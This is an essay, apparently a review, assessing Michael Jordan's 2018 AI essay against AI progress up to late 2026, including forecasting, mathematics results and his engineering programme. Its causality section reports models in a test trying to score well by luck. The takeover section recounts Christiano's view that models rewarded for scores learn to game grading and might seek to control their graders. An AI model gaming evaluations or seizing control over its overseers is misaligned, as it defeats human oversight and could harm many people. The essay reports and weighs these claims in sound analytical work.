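In 2018 Jordan named four open problems: bringing meaning and reasoning into language processing, inferring and representing causes, representing uncertainty in a form computers can handle, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals. He also wrote that computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future".

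The list was accurate when he wrote it. The prediction is harder to judge because he gave no date or probability. He was right if he meant the next five years. Haigh tested an early ChatGPT on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. ChatGPT solved the familiar version, but it still recommended switching when Haigh changed the puzzle so that the host revealed the car. If Jordan meant ten years, the prediction looks likely to be wrong, with more than a year left.

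**Reasoning** has advanced the most. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow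 called this, "for now", the most important result of the year in the field.

Results in physics are similar. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

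Whether this counts as solving "meaning" depends on what Jordan wanted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that language systems worked better when people gave them no linguistic knowledge and let them acquire it (quoted in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune, 2026). Jordan now thinks that asking whether a machine understands is a distraction, and that the important question is whether its behaviour is predictable enough to build on. By that standard he can hardly fault LLMs for lacking meaning, though he can still object that they are unreliable.

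**Uncertainty** offers a better test of reasoning about the real world than mathematics does, because forecasting competitions ask for probabilities of actual events. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *q*. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

A forecaster can't avoid the first term but can minimise the second by being honest. Someone who says 95% when the true chance is 75% raises the expected penalty from 0.1875 to 0.2275.

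AI systems have become very good at this. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These are mostly specialised systems, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind them. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

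Jordan objected in May that an LLM asked how sure it is just mimics what people on the internet say when asked the same thing. This is too strong, because a model that predicts the next word gives a probability to every candidate word, and training penalises inaccurate probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that after this first stage of training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that later training made the match worse.

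In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues traced part of the remaining overconfidence to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing even when it is only 5% sure. If tests instead deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, a model would gain by guessing only when its chance of being right was above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a test would deduct three points. But better grading wouldn't meet Jordan's other demand, that a system become less sure when its data are old.

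**Causality** is less settled. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open questions for AI, such as how a Democratic win in the next election changes the chance of a stock market crash. Even a correct answer might not describe a causal effect, because a weak economy could both help the Democrats win and bring on a crash.

Older studies pointed in opposite directions for a similar reason. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could tell which of two familiar things causes the other with 97% accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023) gave 17 models only a list of which variables were correlated, and most did little better than chance at working out the causes. The first task rewards knowledge that people have already written down, while the second requires working out the answer. Models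 have improved so much since then that neither result is much evidence of what current ones can do. More recently, the two models in Epoch AI's test could run their own experiments, the surest way to find causes, but they used some of them to try to get high scores by luck.

The problem of **long-term goals** is partly solved. METR times human experts on tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In 2018 there were no general-purpose agents that it would have made much sense to measure this way.

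Three hours is still short for a long-term goal. If a project required ten such tasks in a row to succeed, each with an 80% chance of success, its chance of success would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Agents do better when they repair their mistakes, and worse when an early error corrupts the work that follows. Jordan also asked for systems that *formulate* goals, and AISI reported that people still set the priorities in AI research.

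### Who misjudged the pace

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

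The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

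Todd partly blames a mistake about how scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score of a few percent may therefore be only a few doublings from 50%.

None of this measures Jordan's accuracy directly, because he made no numerical forecast and Todd's review begins seven years after the essay. Most of Todd's questions concern tests and revenue, and he isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But his results count against a general rule of discounting excitement about AI. Someone who took "very far" in Jordan's essay to mean several decades, and planned accordingly, would have planned badly.

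Jordan was closer to right about AI's effects on ordinary life than about how fast it would learn to reason, which he underestimated. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Enthusiasts in the late 2010s also overestimated how fast AI would replace people in particular jobs. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, the Swedish breast-screening trial was still testing AI as an assistant to radiologists.

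### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In his rejoinder, Jordan predicted a publicity "spectacle" over this test.

The best-known pass came in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an academic study in which Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turns a user's own words into questions, 23% of the time.

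A perfect imitation would leave judges guessing and score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so something did distinguish it from people, and the judges misread that difference as a sign of humanity. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes a related criticism, that a machine should never "outperform" humans at being human. It also objects that prompt engineering and short conversations make the test much easier than Turing intended.

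Jordan didn't dispute the result. In May 2026 he allowed that LLMs have in some ways solved the AI problem, if one defines it as narrowly as the Turing test does. This was a small concession by then. According to Haigh, textbook writers had dropped the test decades earlier, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

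### Superhuman nightmares

In his 2018 essay, Jordan mentions "superhuman nightmares" only to say that the real issues lie elsewhere. He gives no argument that a machine could not become dangerous, and few of his readers at the time would have expected him to offer one.

In the May interview, Jordan called AGI "a PR term" and said the idea of AI improving itself beyond control was science fiction. He is most bothered by how such talk affects people in their twenties. Famous researchers tell them either that AI will probably wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do, and he finds both messages demoralising when there is so much useful work to do. He worries more about how AI will change the balance between workers and owners than about an AI takeover. On the risks of autonomous software, he pointed to autopilots, which he credits with making air crashes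 much rarer.

Haigh is also suspicious of AI companies' warnings that their own products could end humanity, because these warnings advertise how powerful the products are. He thinks the label "AI" helps, because a warning that "large language models will kill us all" would prompt people to ask how.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI systems on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, tried to answer that question in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

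The mechanism he has in mind is fairly ordinary, as Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*. Developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. A capable enough model might then find that the surest way to keep its scores high is to control the people who score it. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

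Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year and his view that AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the cumulative risk over three years would be about 27%. The estimate is one expert's judgment, and there is no record of past takeovers to check it against. Todd's results lend it only indirect support, because someone can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about what it will do. However, Haigh's suspicion doesn't fit Christiano well, because calling for companies to stop the work is a poor way to advertise it.

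Jordan mostly doesn't engage with the mechanism. He said the more extreme scenarios weren't worth thinking about, "whether it's even true or not". He may be right that such talk discourages some young people, although he offered no survey, and it has drawn others into AI safety research. But discouragement is a reason to choose words carefully, and it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. The autopilot comparison doesn't settle that either, because an autopilot isn't trying to score well with its inspectors. When a geneticist quoted Jordan a risk of 1 in 20, Jordan looked into where the number came from and whether it applied, and Christiano's 1 in 10 deserves the same scrutiny.

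## What would a human-centric engineering discipline consist of?

Jordan proposed a new branch of engineering as an alternative to building machines that imitate people. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, he wrote, and some of these structures fell down in unforeseen ways. He thought societies were now building systems for large-scale inference and decision-making in the same ad hoc way. Builders had the components, such as databases, networks and learning algorithms, but no principles for combining them.

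Bridges still collapse in an established engineering discipline, but engineers elsewhere learn from the failure and build differently. After Scotland's Tay Bridge blew down under a train in 1879, investigators learned that its designer had made no special allowance for wind, and British officials later set a wind pressure that new railway bridges had to withstand. The clinic in Jordan's ultrasound story noticed more diagnoses after its new scanner arrived, but the story includes no system for using that observation to warn other clinics.

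Civil and chemical engineering grew out of physics and chemistry, and Jordan wanted the new field to grow out of ideas that the twentieth century had made precise: information, algorithms, data, uncertainty, computing, inference and optimisation. He added the social sciences and humanities because much of the data would come from people. Unlike steel beams, people can change their behaviour when they learn the formula used to assess them. If a bank announces that it favours applicants with several savings accounts, applicants will open more accounts, and the number of accounts will stop predicting who repays. Deciding how many healthy pregnancies a clinic should put at risk to find one more case of Down syndrome also takes more than statistics.

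Jordan also asked that these systems be "built to work as claimed". He didn't want people to find out afterwards that a medical or transport system had been making fatal errors. Besides achieving good average accuracy, the builder would have to state for whom the system works, under what conditions and how often it fails, and then keep checking after release. In 2025, on the podcast Thriving on Overload, Jordan was still urging people to think "like an engineer and less like a science fiction guru".

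### The problems on his list

Jordan listed several technical problems that he said were not central to research on imitating people. One is handling scattered, contradictory records, a problem hospitals share with the online retailer. A hospital's record may list a blood thinner, while the pharmacy's record shows that the patient stopped collecting it in March. Her surgeon can't wait for every database to agree, so the system has to keep both entries, with their dates and sources, and indicate which is more likely to be current.

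Engineers also have to divide decisions between distant data centres and the devices people use. If a car travelling at 100 km/h sent a camera image to a data centre and waited 0.2 seconds for the answer, it would travel about 5.6 metres further before it began to brake. The car therefore has to handle braking itself, while the data centre can combine reports from thousands of cars to plan routes. Someone must also decide what the car does when remote help comes late, as it did for Waymo during San Francisco's power cut.

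Then there are the people about whom the system has little data, who are usually the majority. A standard statistical remedy is to blend a person's own record with the average for everyone:

estimate = *w* × (own average) + (1 − *w*) × (overall average), where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of observations of that person, and *k* is larger when individual observations are noisy or people differ little from one another. If *k* is 10, a shopper with 200 purchases gets a *w* of 0.95, and a shopper with two purchases gets 0.17. Blending reduces the average error, but it works poorly for unusual people with short records, because the system treats them as nearly typical. In medicine, such a person might have a rare disease.

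Sharing data would help with this, but competitors have good reasons not to share. Jordan therefore gave particular weight to the last item on his list, building incentives and prices into computing systems. He thought such systems could create markets, and that music, literature and journalism badly needed them.

### What Grosz thought was missing

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on AI since 1973, agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline. But Grosz (2019) wrote in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence”* that the essay left out an important lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenges.

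In his rejoinder, Jordan described Grosz as revisiting the "wars" between AI and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) gives a history of that split. AI researchers tried to devise better algorithms, while HCI researchers tried to improve how people used the existing ones. AI came out of mathematics and engineering, and HCI came out of psychology. Grudin thinks half a century was long enough for the two fields to merge, but other forces pushed them apart. This is discouraging for Jordan's plan, which requires many more than two disciplines to cooperate.

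Earlier in 2019, Grosz had warned about "dumb systems that people think are smart", which she feared more than intelligent systems that know their limits (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence*). If she is right, engineers need to test more than the machine to show that a system works as claimed, because part of the danger lies in what users believe about it.

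In *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argued for user control in public debates in 1997, lists two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the consequences of an "autonomy-first" approach. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had not described that software in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

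### A guide other than the brain

Brendan McCord, who had worked on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, objected in his commentary that the brain was the only imaginable guide for AI. Jordan answered with a story about Martians who want to make their clunky computers more intelligent and look to Earth for something to copy. They consider the human brain, but it has around a hundred billion neurons, each an intricate cell, and they can't work out the principles behind it.

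The Martians then notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish it offers, every day. Many small businesses make local decisions, each with only a small part of the relevant information. The system adapts to bad weather, works at small and large scale, and has lasted for thousands of years. Jordan thought the Martians would reasonably call it intelligent and find its rules less mysterious than the brain's.

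One alternative guide is enough to answer McCord's objection. However, the cooks and wholesalers have human brains, so perhaps the market only coordinates intelligence that was already there. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) gives an example that deals with this better, in which mice run a maze with twice as much food on the left as on the right. Mice in such experiments often go left about two thirds of the time, although a lone mouse would do better by always going left. If a single pellet is on the left two times in three, always going left finds it 67% of the time, while going left two thirds of the time finds it only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

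Now suppose there are 300 mice, with 200 pellets on the left and 100 on the right. If every mouse goes left, they share 200 pellets and waste the other 100. If each mouse goes left with probability two thirds, there is about one pellet per mouse on either side, and no mouse has to understand why. Jordan finds it appealing to think that evolution produced the habit for this reason, though the arithmetic alone can't show that it did.

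The restaurant story leaves out that some residents can be unable to afford dinner even when a city's restaurants are fully stocked. Jordan compared markets to gravity, which sometimes makes bridges fall but which no civil engineer can ignore. He expected markets to need regulation and did not claim that they would solve every problem.

### One route for everybody

Jordan's example of a missing market is an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is harmless with few users, but with many it sends them all down the same road and creates the congestion they wanted to avoid. He thought it "absurd" for a company to try to fix this by collecting enough data to work out what each driver wants, because that depends on the moment and the company would have to pry into people's thoughts. He proposed a two-way market in which stretches of street bid for drivers, and drivers decide how much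 a faster trip is worth to them that day.

Pigou's two roads show how this could work. If the app sends everyone down the narrow road, every trip takes 60 minutes, but an even split cuts the narrow road's time to 30. Suppose that half the drivers are in a hurry and would pay $1 to save a minute, and the rest would pay 20 cents. The city then charges $10 to use the narrow road. Once the drivers have split evenly, each faces these costs, counting both time and toll:

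| | Narrow road (30 minutes plus $10) | Wide road (60 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in a hurry | $30 + $10 = $40 | $60 |
| Driver not in a hurry | $6 + $10 = $16 | $12 |

The hurried drivers choose the narrow road and the others choose the wide one, so the toll sorts them without anyone collecting data on their plans. But any toll between $6 and $30 would sort them equally well. Each hurried driver gains $24 if the toll is $6, while at $30 the whole benefit goes to whoever collects the toll, and a private operator would want to charge about that much. Somebody therefore has to decide who sets the toll and who keeps the money, which Jordan doesn't do in his sketch.

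Drivers who can't pay are a more serious problem. A person will pay roughly the benefit of arriving sooner divided by the value of an extra dollar to that person. Suppose a cleaner is late for a shift. Arriving sooner is worth 90 to her on some scale of well-being, and an extra dollar is worth 10, so she will pay up to $9. For an executive, arriving sooner is worth 30 and an extra dollar is worth 2, so he will pay up to $15. At a toll of $10, the executive gets the fast road, although the cleaner would benefit from it three times as much.

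The cleaner is no worse off than with the original app, because the wide road takes 60 minutes either way. On real streets, though, diverted traffic could slow her down. The city could divide the toll money equally among all drivers, which would give her $5 but wouldn't get her to work on time.

Jordan wrote that drivers would pay "in some currency", so the currency need not be money. A city could give every driver the same number of credits each month and forbid people to sell them. Bids would then depend more on urgency and less on wealth, and a driver with time to spare could save credits for another day. But a cleaner whose shift starts at rush hour every morning would soon run out of credits. In 2019 Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, could think of "all sorts of issues and concerns" about Jordan's argument but still found it plausible. That seems right for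 the route app, since prices can solve the congestion but have to come with a separate decision about fairness.

### The programme in 2025

Jordan developed these ideas in his 2025 paper, which calls for a blend of three ways of thinking. Computational thinking covers the design of programs that stay manageable as they grow. Inferential thinking is about people who aren't in the data. A bank that wants its customers' average balance only has to calculate it, but a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will help a new patient has to infer this from past patients. Economic thinking deals with people who know things that others don't and may have reasons to hide them. More data doesn't necessarily remove that kind of uncertainty.

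Academic fields already combine computation, inference and economics in pairs. Machine learning joins computation with inference, econometrics joins inference with economics, and algorithmic game theory joins economics with computation. Jordan wants to combine all three and have universities teach them together. He helped design Data 8, a first-year course at Berkeley that combines programming with statistics and now has more than 1,500 students each semester. He would like to add auctions and contracts to such a course. He doubts that sending computer science students to an ethics class does much to connect them with the humanities.

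The need for economics is clearest when a regulator tests products. In the paper's first version, Jordan imagined an agency that approves self-driving cars. Suppose an unsafe car has a 5% chance of passing the agency's test, the entry fee is $1 million, and a licence is worth $100 million. A company that submits an unsafe car then makes an average profit of 0.05 × 100 − 1 = $4 million, so the agency can expect many unsafe cars to be submitted. If the agency raises the fee to $5 million, that profit falls to zero, while a safe car that passes 80% of the time still earns $75 million on average.

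Jordan and three colleagues proved that contracts of this type can't be gamed if and only if the payoffs can be written as *e-values*. An e-value is a number calculated from the test data that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. With the higher fee, a company gets back 20 times its stake if it passes and nothing if it fails, so a bad product with a 5% chance of passing returns an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the stake. The usual 5% error rate can therefore be much too lax when the reward for passing is large. To apply the result, though, the agency needs a good idea of what a licence is worth, which companies have a reason to understate.

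The paper also returns to the problem of sharing data. A platform that sells its users' data may drive those users away, so it might promise to add random noise to the data before selling it. More noise attracts users, who bring more data, but lowers the price that buyers will pay. Jordan proposes to treat users, platforms and buyers as players in a game to find out whether the market works and, if so, where their choices settle.

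Jordan takes one example from an existing music business. He argues that ordinary streaming services collect the money and have little incentive to pass it on to musicians. In the market he describes, a machine-learning system matches musicians with both listeners and brands that need songs. A brand pays the artist when it uses a song, and other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the artist themselves.

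United Masters, a music company, uses this design. Jordan sits on its board and advised on the market, as he discloses in a footnote. He writes that it has signed over 1.5 million musicians, that brands including the NBA and Bose use their music, and that the system has created jobs. But he gives no figures for what the musicians earn, and signing up with a company isn't a job. He also says streaming platforms have a strong incentive to replace musicians with generative AI. Brands have a similar incentive, at least when they want only background music and not an artist's following.

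Jordan acknowledges that much of this discipline is still missing. Chemical and electrical engineers learned to build large systems from modules, so they could design a plant piece by piece and find the part that failed. Jordan writes that AI is far from that. He says "we are winging it," with no equivalent of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism or Schrödinger's equation, which underlies chemistry.

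The missing equations may matter less than Jordan suggests. Chemical engineers had useful modules before they had the deepest theory. Little proposed dividing chemical plants into unit operations in 1915, and Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. Jordan's field could also begin with parts that work reliably under stated conditions.

### Correcting a million predictions with 400 checks

The clearest example of such a part is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Jordan published with four colleagues in 2023. It lets researchers use a large number of machine predictions without assuming that they are right. They check a small random sample of cases and use the errors in it to correct the overall result:

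corrected estimate = average prediction + average of (true value − prediction) in the checked cases.

In a hypothetical example, a program checks a million patient records for some condition and marks 30% of them yes. Doctors then check 400 records chosen at random and find 28 false positives and 8 missed cases. The 30% figure is therefore too high by (28 − 8)/400, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 25%.

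The errors in the checked records have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the uncertainty in the correction is 0.3/√400 = 0.015. The million predictions add almost nothing to this uncertainty. The resulting 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.28, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Treating the predictions as facts would give an interval of 0.299 to 0.301, which looks more precise but excludes the true value if that is anywhere near 0.25.

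If researchers ignored the program and used only the 400 checked records, the interval would be about 0.21 to 0.29. They would need to check roughly 830 records to match the corrected interval. A worse program would save them less work, and a very bad one could produce a wider interval than the checked records alone. The method doesn't depend on how the program works, so engineers can use it with a neural network that nobody understands.

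Jordan and his colleagues tried the method on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is very accurate overall, but scientists often ask about proteins for which there are few laboratory measurements. The team used its predictions to study whether cells are more likely to attach a certain chemical tag to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Jordan reports that confidence intervals based on AlphaFold alone could be badly biased for such questions, too narrow and in the wrong place. Correcting the intervals with laboratory data removes the bias under standard statistical assumptions. The team found similar bias in several other sciences.

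Jordan also sees an economic use for the method. If a company that sells predictions knows the buyer will check some of them against local data, it has less to gain from slanting them and a reason to improve them where the buyer finds them weak.

The correction applies to averages and similar quantities, so it can't be used to determine whether the program was right about a particular patient. The checked cases must also come from the population in question. If the 400 records came from one hospital and the predictions were 0.12 too high at another, the second hospital would still report 0.25 when the true figure was 0.18. That would repeat the mistake in the ultrasound story, except that the outdated number would be the correction rather than the risk. The clinic in that story couldn't have relied on its amniocentesis results alone, because women who accept the procedure aren't a random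 sample of those with spots on their scans. Birth records would have been a better check if the clinic also counted the pregnancies that ended early.
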